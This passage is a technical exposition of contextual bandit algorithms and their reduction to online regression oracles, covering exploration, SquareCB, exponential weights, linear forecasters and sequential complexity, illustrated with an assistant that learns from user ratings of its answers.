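# Reducing contextual bandits and learning from comparisons to online regression

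## Contextual bandits and the idea of a reduction

In a contextual bandit problem, a learner repeatedly sees a situation, picks one of several actions, and finds out how well that action did but not how the others would have done. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines learns what each one pays only by playing it. "Contextual" means that the learner receives information before each choice, so the best action can differ from one round to the next. Online recommendation and clinical trials are standard applications. *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) places the problem about halfway between supervised learning, where every example comes with its full answer, and reinforcement learning, where actions also change what happens next.

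An assistant might have K candidate answers to each prompt a user writes. It shows the user one candidate, and the user rates it. The assistant never observes how the user would have rated the other K − 1.

### The protocol

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, define the problem over T rounds. In round t the learner sees a context $x_t$ (the prompt), picks an action $a_t$ from {1, …, K} (which answer to show), and observes the loss $\ell_t(a_t)$, a number between 0 and 1. A five-star rating might count as a loss of 0 and a one-star rating as a loss of 1. The reward is one minus the loss, so the two are interchangeable. We use losses until we introduce comparisons between two actions, and rewards after that.

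A policy is a fixed rule that assigns an action to every context. The learner aims to lose little more than the best policy would have lost. If there were only a few possible contexts, the learner could run a separate bandit algorithm for each. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) show in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that the excess loss of this approach grows with the square root of the number of contexts. The approach doesn't work for prompts, because almost no prompt comes up twice. The learner has to apply what it learned from one prompt to similar ones.

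It does so through a class F of functions, each of which predicts the loss of any action in any context. F could hold all linear functions of some features, or all decision trees of a certain depth, or every setting of the weights of a given neural network. Each f in F induces a policy, the one that always takes the action with the lowest predicted loss:

$$\pi_f(x) = \arg\min_{a} f(x,a).$$

The policies that arise this way make up the policy class Π.

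Most of the theory then assumes realizability: F contains the true mean loss function, written $f^\star$, so that $f^\star(x,a)$ is the expected loss of action a whenever the context is x. Individual ratings may be as noisy as they like; the assumption concerns only their averages. It is still a strong demand. In the example, some setting of the network's weights would have to give the true average rating of every candidate answer to every prompt. Under realizability the best policy is $\pi^\star$, the one that $f^\star$ induces, and the decision regret of the learner is

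$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{CB}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\, \ell_t(a_t) - \ell_t(\pi^\star(x_t)) \,\bigr].$$

A regret of 500 after 10,000 rounds means the learner did worse than the best policy by an average of 0.05 per round. If regret grows more slowly than T, this average gap goes to zero. The best policy may choose a different action for every prompt, so it is much harder to match than the single action that does best overall.

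The easier case assumes that contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, as if each prompt came from a new user who knew nothing of the earlier conversations. The harder case allows adversarial contexts, which may arise in any way, including in response to the learner's earlier actions. Real prompts are at least partly like this, because a user who gets a poor answer may rephrase the question, and the next context then depends on the last action. In both cases the losses are random, with mean $f^\star$ given the context and the action. The regret compares the learner with $\pi^\star$ on the contexts that actually occurred, so the learner gets no credit for steering towards easy prompts, whereas in reinforcement learning it would.

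### Why the learner has to explore

The greedy method fits a predictor to the ratings so far and always shows the answer with the lowest predicted loss. This obvious method can fail badly even with two actions and no context, as an example from Foster and Rakhlin's monograph shows (restated here in losses). Action 1 always has loss 1/2. Action 2 has loss 0 with probability 3/4 and loss 1 otherwise, so its mean loss is 1/4 and it is the better choice. The greedy learner tries each action once, then always plays the one with the lower average loss so far.

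With probability 1/4, the single trial of action 2 comes out at 1. The average for action 1 is then 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 forever because that loss never varies. The average for action 2 is 1, and it also stays put, because the learner never plays action 2 again and so never collects the data that would correct it. From there on the learner loses 1/4 per round in expectation, for as long as the game lasts. (The first trial is not the only danger. A bad run later on does the same damage, and a short random-walk calculation puts the chance of ever getting stuck at one third, if ties go to action 2.)

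The greedy choice fails because the learner sees only the loss of the action it plays. If it saw both losses in every round, its average for action 2 would fall toward 1/4 whatever it played, and the greedy choice would soon be right. With feedback on the chosen action only, a learner that wrongly rates an action as worse avoids it and gets no data to correct the estimate. The learner must therefore sometimes play actions that look worse than the best one, and incur extra loss by doing so.

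How the algorithm explores strongly affects its regret. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, plays a uniformly random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Its regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for the best methods. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000. ε-greedy does worse because its uniform draws keep trying actions that the data ruled out long ago.

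### Oracles and reductions

By 2002 the problem had a satisfactory statistical solution, an algorithm called Exp4. It keeps a weight on every policy in Π, raises the weights of policies that do well, and achieves regret of order $\sqrt{KT \log|\Pi|}$, which is optimal for finite classes in general. This bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so the learner can compete with an enormous number of policies. However, the running time is proportional to |Π|. With $2^{100}$ policies, the logarithm is about 69, so the regret bound is still useful, but no computer could go through the policies one by one.

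Supervised learning has the same difficulty, but methods such as gradient descent can search a class of neural networks without listing every setting of the weights. A reduction uses such methods to solve bandit problems. It treats a supervised learning procedure as an oracle, meaning a subroutine that can work in any way as long as it meets a stated guarantee, and builds the bandit learner around calls to it. The proof then bounds the learner's regret in terms of the oracle's error.

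A reduction saves work, since someone who wants to move from decision trees to neural networks can swap the oracle and keep the exploration method and its proof. It also separates generalizing across contexts from deciding which actions to try, two problems that are hard for different reasons. But its guarantee is of little help if no one can build the oracle, and earlier reductions had trouble with this requirement or with the conditions they needed for low regret.

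### Classification oracles

The longest line of work used an oracle for cost-sensitive classification. The oracle takes a list of contexts, each with a loss for each of the K actions, and returns the policy in Π with the smallest total loss. Researchers call these methods agnostic because they do not assume realizability, which means that some function in a given class describes the losses correctly. The learner competes with the best policy in Π whether or not that assumption holds.

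A bandit learner cannot fill in the list directly, since it sees only one of the K losses for each context. It can instead estimate the list with inverse propensity scoring. If the learner chose an action with probability p and saw loss ℓ, it records ℓ/p for that action and 0 for all the others. For example, an answer shown with probability 0.1 that drew a loss of 0.5 is recorded as a loss of 5. A single entry can be far from the true loss, but the entries are right on average because dividing by p exactly offsets how rarely the action is chosen. However, their variance becomes very large as p gets small.

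Agarwal and colleagues control that variance explicitly. At certain rounds, their algorithm computes a distribution over policies that meets two kinds of constraint. The policies in the distribution must have low estimated regret on average, and the distribution must play the actions of every policy in Π often enough to keep that policy's estimate reliable, with more precision for policies that look good. The algorithm starts from an empty distribution and calls the oracle repeatedly. Each call either finds a policy whose constraint fails, which then gets more weight, or certifies that there is none. The regret is of order $\sqrt{KT \log(T|\Pi|)}$, which is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

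The algorithm makes roughly $\sqrt{KT/\log|\Pi|}$ oracle calls over all $T$ rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that is a few hundred calls for ten actions, a million rounds and $2^{100}$ policies. In 2011, Dudík and colleagues published a method with the same regret that needed on the order of $T^5$ calls. They came to call it "the monster paper", which explains the titles *Taming the Monster* (2014) and *Bypassing the Monster* (2020). *Bypassing the Monster* shows how much of the remaining computation can be avoided by assuming realizability.

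However, the oracle must find the best policy on an arbitrary list of losses, which is computationally intractable even for simple policy classes. Implementations therefore use heuristics, and the guarantee no longer applies. The algorithm also works on the whole history at once. It keeps a table of action probabilities for every past context, rewrites the losses, and passes all the data back to the oracle, so memory grows in proportion to T. The proof also requires the contexts to be independent.

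Agarwal and colleagues tested a streaming variant of the algorithm they had analysed, processing examples one at a time. They ran it on a document classification task with 781,265 examples, converted into a bandit problem. In 12 seconds it reached an error of 0.053, close to the 0.051 of an ordinary classifier that saw every correct label. Its classification oracle was already built from squared-error regression, but the variant did not yet have a regret guarantee.

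### Confidence bounds from a regression oracle

*Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (Foster, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) uses regression as the oracle. The oracle returns the function in F with the smallest weighted squared error on a batch of observed losses. This problem has a closed-form solution for linear classes, and gradient methods solve it reasonably well for neural networks. The method needs no inverse propensity scores, because it fits the function only to losses the learner observed, but it does assume realizability.

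The algorithm uses confidence bounds to explore. It takes all functions in F whose squared error on the data is close to the minimum and, for each action in the current context, finds the lowest loss that any of these functions predicts. One variant then plays the action with the lowest such value. This follows the principle of "optimism in the face of uncertainty", since the algorithm assumes that each action's loss is as low as the data plausibly allow. The same principle underlies UCB algorithms, whose name stands for "upper confidence bound" because they are usually stated for rewards rather than losses.

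The oracle can be used to compute an action's lowest plausible loss without a search through F. The algorithm adds one invented observation to the data, in which the action has the impossible loss of −1, and uses the oracle to fit the combined data. It then increases the weight on that observation until the fit to the real data has worsened by exactly the permitted amount. The action's predicted loss at that point is the bound. If F is convex, a binary search finds the right weight in a few oracle calls.

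In the experiments, this matched or beat the alternatives on nearly all datasets, but the proofs of low regret require conditions on the distribution of contexts. Roughly, functions that fit past data well must seldom disagree about a new context. When this fails, optimism can go wrong in the opposite way from greed, as a construction by Foster and colleagues shows. Here is a version of it in terms of losses.

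There are N contexts and two actions. In every context, the good action has loss 1/2 and the bad action has loss 1. Besides this true function, F contains N "defectors". The i-th defector agrees with the true function except in context i, where it assigns loss 1 to the good action and loss 0 to the bad action. When context i first comes up, the i-th defector fits all past observations perfectly, because it differs from the true function only in that context. As far as the learner can tell, the bad action might therefore have loss 0. The optimistic learner tries it, incurs an extra loss of 1/2, and rules out only that defector. The same thing happens in each new context.

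What the learner learns from each new context doesn't help it with later ones, so after N new contexts the regret is N/2, although F has only N + 1 members. With a million contexts, each appearing once, the regret is 500,000, while $\sqrt{KT\log|F|}$ is about 5,300.

Foster and colleagues call the instance "rather pathological" and take their experiments as evidence that such cases do not arise in practice. That seems fair for the datasets they tried, but the conditions that rule out the bad case are hard to check before deployment, and a neural network is flexible enough that it would be risky to assume there are no defectors. Like the classification approach, the method also needs a lot of memory, because computing each confidence bound requires refitting to the stored data.

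### A rule from 1999

A solution had already been published before this work. Abe and Long (1999), in *Associative Reinforcement Learning Using Linear Probabilistic Concepts*, studied the case where losses are linear in known features. Foster and Rakhlin credit them with essentially the first formulation of the contextual bandit problem. Abe and Long also gave a simple rule for choosing actions, which converts predicted scores directly into probabilities. The worse an action looks compared with the best one, the less probability it gets. The rule uses neither confidence bounds nor a distribution over policies. Later research on linear bandits turned to confidence bounds, and the rule received little attention.

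What Foster and Rakhlin noticed in 2020 is that the rule does not need linearity. They combined it with an online regression oracle, that is, any predictor that forecasts each loss before seeing it and keeps its total squared error close to that of the best function in F, on every sequence. They named the combination SquareCB and proved that, under realizability, its decision regret is at most a constant times

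$$\sqrt{K\,T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$$

with high probability, up to a term for the chance of failure, where $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ bounds the oracle's excess squared error. For a finite class a suitable oracle has $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ of order log|F|, which gives back the $\sqrt{KT\log|F|}$ of Exp4 without the enumeration. In the defector example the bound therefore holds with log(N + 1) where optimism paid N. The contexts may be adversarial. The learner stores no data beyond what the predictor itself keeps, and each round costs K predictions and one update.

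When Foster and Rakhlin published SquareCB, they knew of no general-purpose algorithm with provably optimal regret that was in large-scale use. Their monograph now reports that SquareCB is included in Vowpal Wabbit, the open-source learning library behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer, and in Meta's Pearl library. It also lists Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the companies with documented deployments of SquareCB or its action rule.

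## The online regression oracle

In each round t, an online regression oracle receives an input $z_t = (x_t, a_t)$, made up of a context and an action, and outputs a prediction $\hat y_t$ between 0 and 1. It then receives the outcome $y_t$ and updates its internal state. For the assistant, the input is a prompt plus the answer shown, and the outcome is the loss that the user's rating implies.

The learner also needs predictions for the actions it does not play. Before the update, it queries the oracle on $(x_t, a)$ for each of the $K$ actions to get $\hat y_t(x_t, a)$, without changing the oracle's internal state. It then observes an outcome only for the action it plays, so the oracle makes one update per round.

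### Two guarantees and the step between them

Foster and Rakhlin give two alternative requirements for the oracle. The regret guarantee (their Assumption 2a) compares its squared error with that of the best function in F:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat y_t - y_t)^2 - \inf_{f \in F} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (f(z_t) - y_t)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T).$$

The oracle's guarantee must hold for every sequence of inputs and outcomes, even one that an adversary picks in response to the predictions. It does not assume realizability. If every function in the class F fits badly, the oracle may predict badly too.

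The estimation guarantee (Assumption 2b) does assume realizability, and it measures the distance to the true mean loss instead of to the noisy outcomes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat y_t - f^\star(z_t))^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T).$$

The inputs may again be arbitrary, but each outcome must now be random with mean $f^\star(z_t)$. A bandit learner needs this condition because the best action depends on mean losses.

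An oracle with the regret guarantee also has the estimation guarantee, up to constants. Let $M_t$ be the excess squared error over $f^\star$ in round t. Expanding the squares gives

$$M_t = (\hat y_t - f^\star(z_t))^2 + 2\,(\hat y_t - f^\star(z_t))(f^\star(z_t) - y_t).$$

The oracle fixes $\hat y_t$ before the outcome arrives, and the outcome has mean $f^\star(z_t)$, so the last term is zero on average. The expected excess loss therefore equals the squared distance between $\hat y_t$ and $f^\star(z_t)$. For example, suppose the loss is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and the oracle predicts 0.5. Its expected squared error is 0.25, whereas predicting the true mean, 0.3, would give 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the square of 0.5 − 0.3.

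Since $f^\star$ belongs to F, the sum of the $M_t$ is at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$. In expectation, then, the total squared distance is no larger than the oracle regret. A statement that holds with high probability takes one more step, because the $M_t$ fluctuate around their means. Let $p_{t,a}$ be the probability with which the learner plays action a in round t, and let

$$D_t = \sum_{a} p_{t,a}\,(\hat y_t(x_t,a) - f^\star(x_t,a))^2$$

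be the mean of $M_t$ given the past and the context, before the learner draws its action. The differences $D_t - M_t$ have mean zero and are at most 2 in size. For such sequences, Freedman's inequality states that for any s between 0 and 1/2, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sum_t (D_t - M_t) \;\le\; s \sum_t \mathrm{Var}_t + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{s},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the conditional variance of $M_t$. A cruder inequality would add a term of order $\sqrt{T}$ here. Squared error avoids it because its noise shrinks along with its mean. $M_t$ factors into $(\hat y_t - f^\star)(\hat y_t + f^\star - 2y_t)$, and the second factor is at most 2 in size, so the variance is at most $4D_t$. With s = 1/8, the variance term is at most half of $\sum_t D_t$. Moving it to the left side and doubling gives

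$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + 16\log(1/\delta).$$

If an oracle starts with the estimation guarantee, a similar argument gives the bound $2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + 4\log(1/\delta)$. The argument is still necessary because the guarantee covers only the actions played, while $D_t$ averages over all the actions the learner might have played.

These constants are small enough to be useful. With $2^{100}$ functions, an oracle can achieve regret of $2\log|F| \approx 139$, which makes the bound about 351 at δ = 0.01. Over a million rounds, this corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.019 on a loss scale from 0 to 1.

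### Why the inputs are never independent

Suppose each prompt comes from a new user, independently of the others. The oracle's inputs still depend on the past, because each one contains an action. If the first few long answers draw bad ratings, the predicted loss of long answers rises and the learner shows fewer of them. The oracle then receives mostly short answers, so its early errors have changed the data it must predict later. Foster and Rakhlin point out that independent contexts would remove the need for a guarantee under adaptively chosen contexts, but that their analysis would still need one for adaptively chosen actions.

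Refitting F to all past data before each round, the natural way to build a predictor, does not meet this requirement. In a simple example from Foster and Rakhlin's monograph, F contains only the constants 0 and 1, the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, and ties go to the constant 0. In odd rounds the constants are tied, so the predictor outputs 0 and the outcome is 1. In even rounds the constant 1 fits the past data better, so the predictor outputs 1 and the outcome is 0. The predictor is wrong in every round, while either constant is wrong in only half of them.

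Those outcomes violate realizability, but refitting can also fail when it holds. Take the class with N defectors, each wrong in a single context, and let the contexts arrive in order, with ties going to the lowest-numbered defector. Refitting then selects the i-th defector just before context i appears. It is off by 1/2 for the good action and by 1 for the bad one, and the total squared error is at least N/4. (With independent contexts, a different argument makes room for predictors trained in batches.)

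### Exponential weights for finite classes

A forecaster that averages over many functions avoids this problem. Exponential weights starts by giving every f in F a weight of 1. On input $z_t$ it predicts the weighted average of the values $f(z_t)$. After the outcome $y_t$ arrives, it multiplies the weight of each f by $e^{-\beta (f(z_t) - y_t)^2}$, where the learning rate β is 1/2.

The bound on its regret follows from exp-concavity. For p and y in [0, 1], the function $e^{-\beta(p-y)^2}$ is concave in p whenever β ≤ 1/2, since its second derivative has the sign of $2\beta(p-y)^2 - 1$. A concave function of an average is at least the average of the function. Writing $W_t$ for the total weight before round t, this gives

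$$e^{-\beta(\hat y_t - y_t)^2} \;\ge\; \sum_{f \in F} \frac{w_t(f)}{W_t}\, e^{-\beta(f(z_t)-y_t)^2} \;=\; \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}.$$

Multiplying over all rounds cancels the intermediate totals and leaves $W_{T+1}/W_1$ on the right. The initial weight $W_1$ is |F|, and the final weight is at least that of any single f, so

$$e^{-\beta \sum_t (\hat y_t - y_t)^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{|F|}\, e^{-\beta \sum_t (f(z_t)-y_t)^2}.$$

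Taking logarithms and dividing by −β shows that the regret is at most log|F|/β, which is 2 log|F|. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) states this bound for exp-concave losses in general, and *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) has a short, similar proof. No step depends on how the inputs or outcomes are generated, so an adversary may choose both.

Here are three rounds with two candidate functions, f and g.

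| Round | f's share of the weight | f predicts | g predicts | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.441 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.385 | 0 | 0.148 |

In round 1, f has a squared error of 0.01 and g of 0.81. Their weights become $e^{-0.005} = 0.995$ and $e^{-0.405} = 0.667$, so f's share rises to 0.599. In round 2 the loss is 1, which is closer to g's prediction, and f's share falls to 0.525. Over the three rounds the forecaster's total squared error is 0.711, compared with 0.66 for f and 1.34 for g, so its regret is about 0.05. The regret bound for two functions is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, regardless of the number of rounds.

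When outcomes are 0 or 1, replacing the weighted average with a formula from *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) allows β = 2, which reduces the bound to ½ log|F|. Either way, the forecaster updates every function in every round. This is also why Exp4 is impractical for large classes, which need forecasters that exploit their structure.

### Two forecasters for linear classes

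Suppose the input is a vector $z_t$ of d features with length at most 1, and F contains the functions $\langle\theta, z\rangle$ with $\|\theta\| \le 1$. The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster keeps a d × d matrix A, initially λ times the identity, and a vector b, initially zero. In each round it:

1. adds $z_t z_t^\top$ to A,
2. predicts $\langle A^{-1} b,\, z_t\rangle$,
3. adds $y_t z_t$ to b once the outcome is known.

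This is ridge regression, the standard form of least squares with a penalty on large θ, except that A already includes the current input. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes this as fitting the past data plus the current input with an imagined label of 0, which shrinks predictions towards zero. With one feature that always equals 1, λ = 1, and three past outcomes of 0.5, ridge regression predicts 1.5/4 = 0.375 and this forecaster predicts 1.5/5 = 0.3. To score K answers, the learner temporarily adds each answer's features to A, and keeps only the features of the answer it shows.

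*Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) includes a proof that, for outcomes of size at most 1, the regret against any θ is at most

$$\lambda\|\theta\|^2 + \log\det\Bigl(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\textstyle\sum_t z_t z_t^\top\Bigr).$$

The determinant grows quickly only when inputs point in directions that earlier inputs have barely covered, and there are only d independent directions. With λ = 1, the whole bound is at most 1 + d log(1 + T/d), which is the d log(T/d) rate that Foster and Rakhlin use. *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) states this form of the bound with explicit constants.

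The limit on the size of θ matters because, as *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves, no forecaster can guarantee sublinear regret uniformly over all θ when there are two or more features, even if the inputs are bounded. The comparison with a single fixed θ matters too. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) considers outcomes that are −1 in the first half of the rounds and +1 in the second. The forecaster settles near −1 and adapts too slowly after the switch. If users' tastes changed this way, the forecaster would still meet its guarantee, but only because no fixed θ would do well either.

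Online gradient descent is cheaper, since it stores only a vector θ, initially zero. It predicts $\langle\theta_t, z_t\rangle$, computes the gradient $g_t = 2(\langle\theta_t, z_t\rangle - y_t)z_t$, moves θ by $-\alpha g_t$, and projects the result back onto the unit ball. Each step changes the squared distance to any comparison point θ in the ball by at most

$$-2\alpha\langle g_t,\, \theta_t - \theta\rangle + \alpha^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

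The loss is convex, so the regret in round t is at most $\langle g_t, \theta_t - \theta\rangle$. The squared distance between $\theta_t$ and $\theta$ starts at no more than 1 and is never negative, and the gradient has length at most 4. Summing over rounds therefore bounds the regret by $1/(2\alpha) + 8\alpha T$, which equals $4\sqrt{T}$ for $\alpha = 1/(4\sqrt{T})$. This bound does not depend on the dimension, and Foster and Rakhlin note that the method even extends to kernel classes, which can have infinitely many features.

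Over a million rounds, the gradient-descent bound is 4,000 in any dimension. The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth bound is about 217 with 20 features and about 6,900 with 1,000. Both methods can predict values outside [0, 1], but clipping the predictions to that range never increases the squared error, because the outcomes lie within it.

### GLMtron for generalized linear models

A generalized linear model passes a linear score through a fixed link function σ, so that $f(z) = \sigma(\langle\theta, z\rangle)$. The logistic link, for example, keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. The squared error is then not convex in θ, so the argument for gradient descent no longer applies.

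GLMtron gets around this by leaving the slope of σ out of the gradient. It predicts $\sigma(\langle\theta_t, z_t\rangle)$ and otherwise runs gradient descent with

$$g_t = 2\,(\sigma(\langle\theta_t, z_t\rangle) - y_t)\,z_t.$$

Let u be the current score $\langle\theta_t, z_t\rangle$ and v the true score $\langle\theta^\star, z_t\rangle$. If σ never decreases and its slope is at most 1, then

$$(\sigma(u) - \sigma(v))^2 \;\le\; (\sigma(u) - \sigma(v))(u - v).$$

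The right side is half the expected value of $\langle g_t, \theta_t - \theta^\star\rangle$. The distance argument for gradient descent bounds the sum of these products whether or not $g_t$ is a true gradient, and a martingale inequality bounds the noise. Foster and Rakhlin show that, with probability 1 − δ, the total squared distance to $f^\star$ is of order $\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}$, which again does not depend on the dimension. The proof needs outcomes with mean $\sigma(v)$, so GLMtron has the estimation guarantee but not the regret guarantee.

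If the slope of σ is at least some c > 0, a variant that also tracks the directions of past inputs achieves a bound of order $d\log T/c^2$, up to logarithmic factors and a term that depends on the failure probability. For the logistic link with scores between −1 and 1, c is about 0.197, so $1/c^2$ is about 26.

### Other losses that work

The estimation guarantee concerns only the distance between the oracle's predictions and $f^\star$, so an oracle may minimize another loss, provided that a small excess in that loss implies that its predictions are close to $f^\star$. Log loss, the negative log of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, has this property. For outcomes of 0 or 1, its expected excess over the loss of $f^\star$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is at least $2(\hat y_t - f^\star(z_t))^2$ by Pinsker's inequality.

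With log loss and β = 1, exponential weights becomes Bayesian averaging, which multiplies each function's weight by the probability it gave to the outcome. The concavity inequality is then an equality, and the regret is at most log|F|. The expected total squared distance to $f^\star$ is therefore at most ½ log|F|.

Foster and Rakhlin describe the general condition as strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola, so a prediction far from the minimum has a clearly larger loss. The expected loss must also be smallest at the true mean. Absolute error doesn't meet this second requirement. If the outcome is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, the best prediction under absolute error is 0, although the mean is 0.4.

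Curvature also makes the regret small. For arbitrary bounded losses, Foster and Rakhlin's monograph proves a bound of $\sqrt{T\log|F|/2}$ for a randomized version of exponential weights. With $2^{100}$ functions and a million rounds, this bound is about 5,900, compared with 139 for squared error. Even with squared error, gradient descent on a linear class has a regret bound that grows as $\sqrt{T}$, because the loss is curved in the prediction but flat in every direction of θ perpendicular to the input.

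### Calibration, confidence intervals and "don't know"

A predictor is calibrated if, for each value it forecasts, the average loss over the rounds with that forecast equals the forecast. This is too weak for choosing actions. Suppose one answer has a mean loss of 0.2, another has 0.8, and the learner shows them equally often. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, but it predicts the same loss for both answers, and its total squared distance to $f^\star$ grows by 0.09 in every round.

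The oracle also doesn't provide confidence intervals, because its guarantee limits the total error without specifying the rounds in which it occurs. For example, with a total error of 351 over a million rounds, 351 predictions could each be off by 1, without warning, while the rest are exact. One can build a confidence set from the predictions by collecting every function in F that stays close to them on past inputs. But those functions may still give very different values on a new input, and bandit algorithms that rely on such sets have the weaknesses of optimism.

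A "knows what it knows" learner does give a warning, because on each input it must either predict to within a fixed accuracy or output "don't know". It may output "don't know" only a limited number of times. Foster and Rakhlin note that this is a much stronger requirement than low regret, and that such learners exist only for certain structured classes. In the example of the defectors, when the bad action comes up in a new context, the data don't determine whether its loss is 0 or 1, so a "knows what it knows" learner has to output "don't know" in all N contexts. Exponential weights, by contrast, has a total squared error of at most 2 log(N + 1) on the same noiseless sequence, which is about 28 for a million contexts.

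## Sequential complexity and the smallest error an online predictor can guarantee

Exponential weights has an oracle regret of at most 2 log|F|, but this bound is infinite for an infinite class, and most classes of interest are infinite. Statisticians usually get around this by counting functions only according to their values on the data. Take the threshold functions on [0, 1], where $f_\theta(x)$ is 1 if $x \ge \theta$ and 0 otherwise. There are infinitely many, but T fixed inputs cut the interval into at most T + 1 pieces, and two thresholds in the same piece agree on every input. A forecaster that knew the inputs in advance could run exponential weights on T + 1 representatives. Its regret would be at most 2 log(T + 1), or about 28 over a million rounds. (*Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (2025) studies forecasters that have this kind of advance knowledge, or predictions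 of the inputs.)

Independent inputs are about as easy. If the outcomes have no noise, the t-th input leaves the forecaster in doubt only if it lands closer to θ than every earlier input on the same side. At most two of the first t inputs can be the closest on their side, so by symmetry the t-th is one of them with probability at most 2/t. Over a million rounds, the expected number of doubtful rounds is below 29.

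### Inputs that bisect

Now let each input depend on the earlier outcomes. Nature draws θ uniformly from [0, 1] before the game and keeps it secret. The first input is 0.5, and every later input is the midpoint of the interval in which θ can still lie. If θ is 0.3, the first four inputs are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, and their outcomes are 1, 0, 1 and 1.

Given the past, θ is uniform on the remaining interval, so the next outcome is a fair coin flip. Any prediction therefore has expected squared error at least 1/4, while $f_\theta$ predicts every outcome exactly, so the expected oracle regret is at least T/4. A forecaster that always outputs 1/2 has regret at most T/4, so this is the smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee for thresholds.

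Realizability holds here and there is no noise, so no forecaster can achieve the weaker estimation guarantee either. The sequence doesn't depend on the forecaster's predictions, because θ fixes all of it in advance. Prediction is still hard because the past outcomes never determine the value of $f^\star$ at the next input.

In this example, poor predictions lead to poor decisions, which is not always the case. Let action 1 have loss $f_\theta(x)$ and let action 2 always have loss 1/2. Given the past, both actions have an expected loss of 1/2 in every round, so every learner loses T/2 in expectation, however it explores. A learner that plays action 2 can still work out the missing outcome from the direction in which the next context moves, but the next coin flip is independent of past outcomes. The best policy plays action 1 when its loss is 0 and action 2 otherwise. It loses 0 or 1/2 with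 equal probability in each round, for an expected total of T/4. The expected decision regret is therefore T/4 for every learner.

With independent contexts, a learner can play action 1 whenever it is uncertain. Over a million rounds, this adds at most 1/2 to its regret in each of fewer than 29 rounds, so its expected regret is below 15, compared with 250,000 for the bisecting contexts. A complexity measure that has the same value in both cases cannot predict decision regret under adversarial contexts.

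The construction needs contexts of unlimited precision. With 64-bit contexts, the bisection ends after 64 rounds, and the regret stops growing at 16.

### Trees, covers and shattering

The possible inputs in the bisecting game form a binary tree, with 1/2 at the root, 1/4 and 3/4 below it, and so on. *Online Nonparametric Regression* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2014) uses such trees to describe inputs in general. A tree of depth T has an input at every node. A path is a sequence of signs $\omega = (\omega_1, \dots, \omega_T)$, each +1 or −1, and the input $z_t(\omega)$ on level t depends only on the first t − 1 signs. A fixed sample is the special case in which all nodes on a level have the same input.

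On the first two levels of the bisecting tree, thresholds can produce every sequence of outcomes:

| Outcomes | Inputs on the path | A threshold with these outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/4 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/4 | 0.4 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2, 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 0, 0 | 1/2, 3/4 | 0.9 |

On two fixed inputs they can produce only three of the four. At depth T the comparison is $2^T$ against T + 1.

A sequential cover at scale ε is a set V of trees with a number at each node. For every f in F and every path ω, it must contain a tree v that stays close to f on that path:

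$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f(z_t(\omega)) - v_t(\omega)\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2.$$

The sequential entropy H(ε) is the logarithm of the size of the smallest cover, for the worst tree of inputs. The choice of v may depend on the path as well as on f, so a cover can be much smaller than the number of functions. For example, a "spike" is a function that equals 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. A tree of depth 20 with distinct inputs has more than a million inputs, each with its own spike. But each spike equals 1 at most once along any path, so 21 trees cover them all exactly: one that is 0 everywhere and, for each level, one that is 1 on that level and 0 elsewhere. The defectors, each wrong in a single context, have nearly the same structure, and even infinitely many of them have a sequential entropy of only log(T + 1).

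Thresholds are at the other extreme. Suppose a tree v must be within less than 1/2 of the right function at every node of a path in the bisecting tree. Rounding the value of v at the root to 0 or 1 gives the first outcome, which determines the next node, and so on down to the bottom. Each v therefore serves the threshold that belongs to one path only, and a cover needs $2^T$ trees. (Averaging the error over the path, as in the definition above, changes the entropy only by a constant factor at small scales.)

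The sequential fat-shattering dimension measures how long nature can keep this up. F shatters a tree at scale ε if there is a second tree w of numbers, the witness, such that for every path ω some f in F satisfies

$$\omega_t\,\bigl(f(z_t(\omega)) - w_t(\omega)\bigr) \;\ge\; \varepsilon/2 \quad\text{on every level } t.$$

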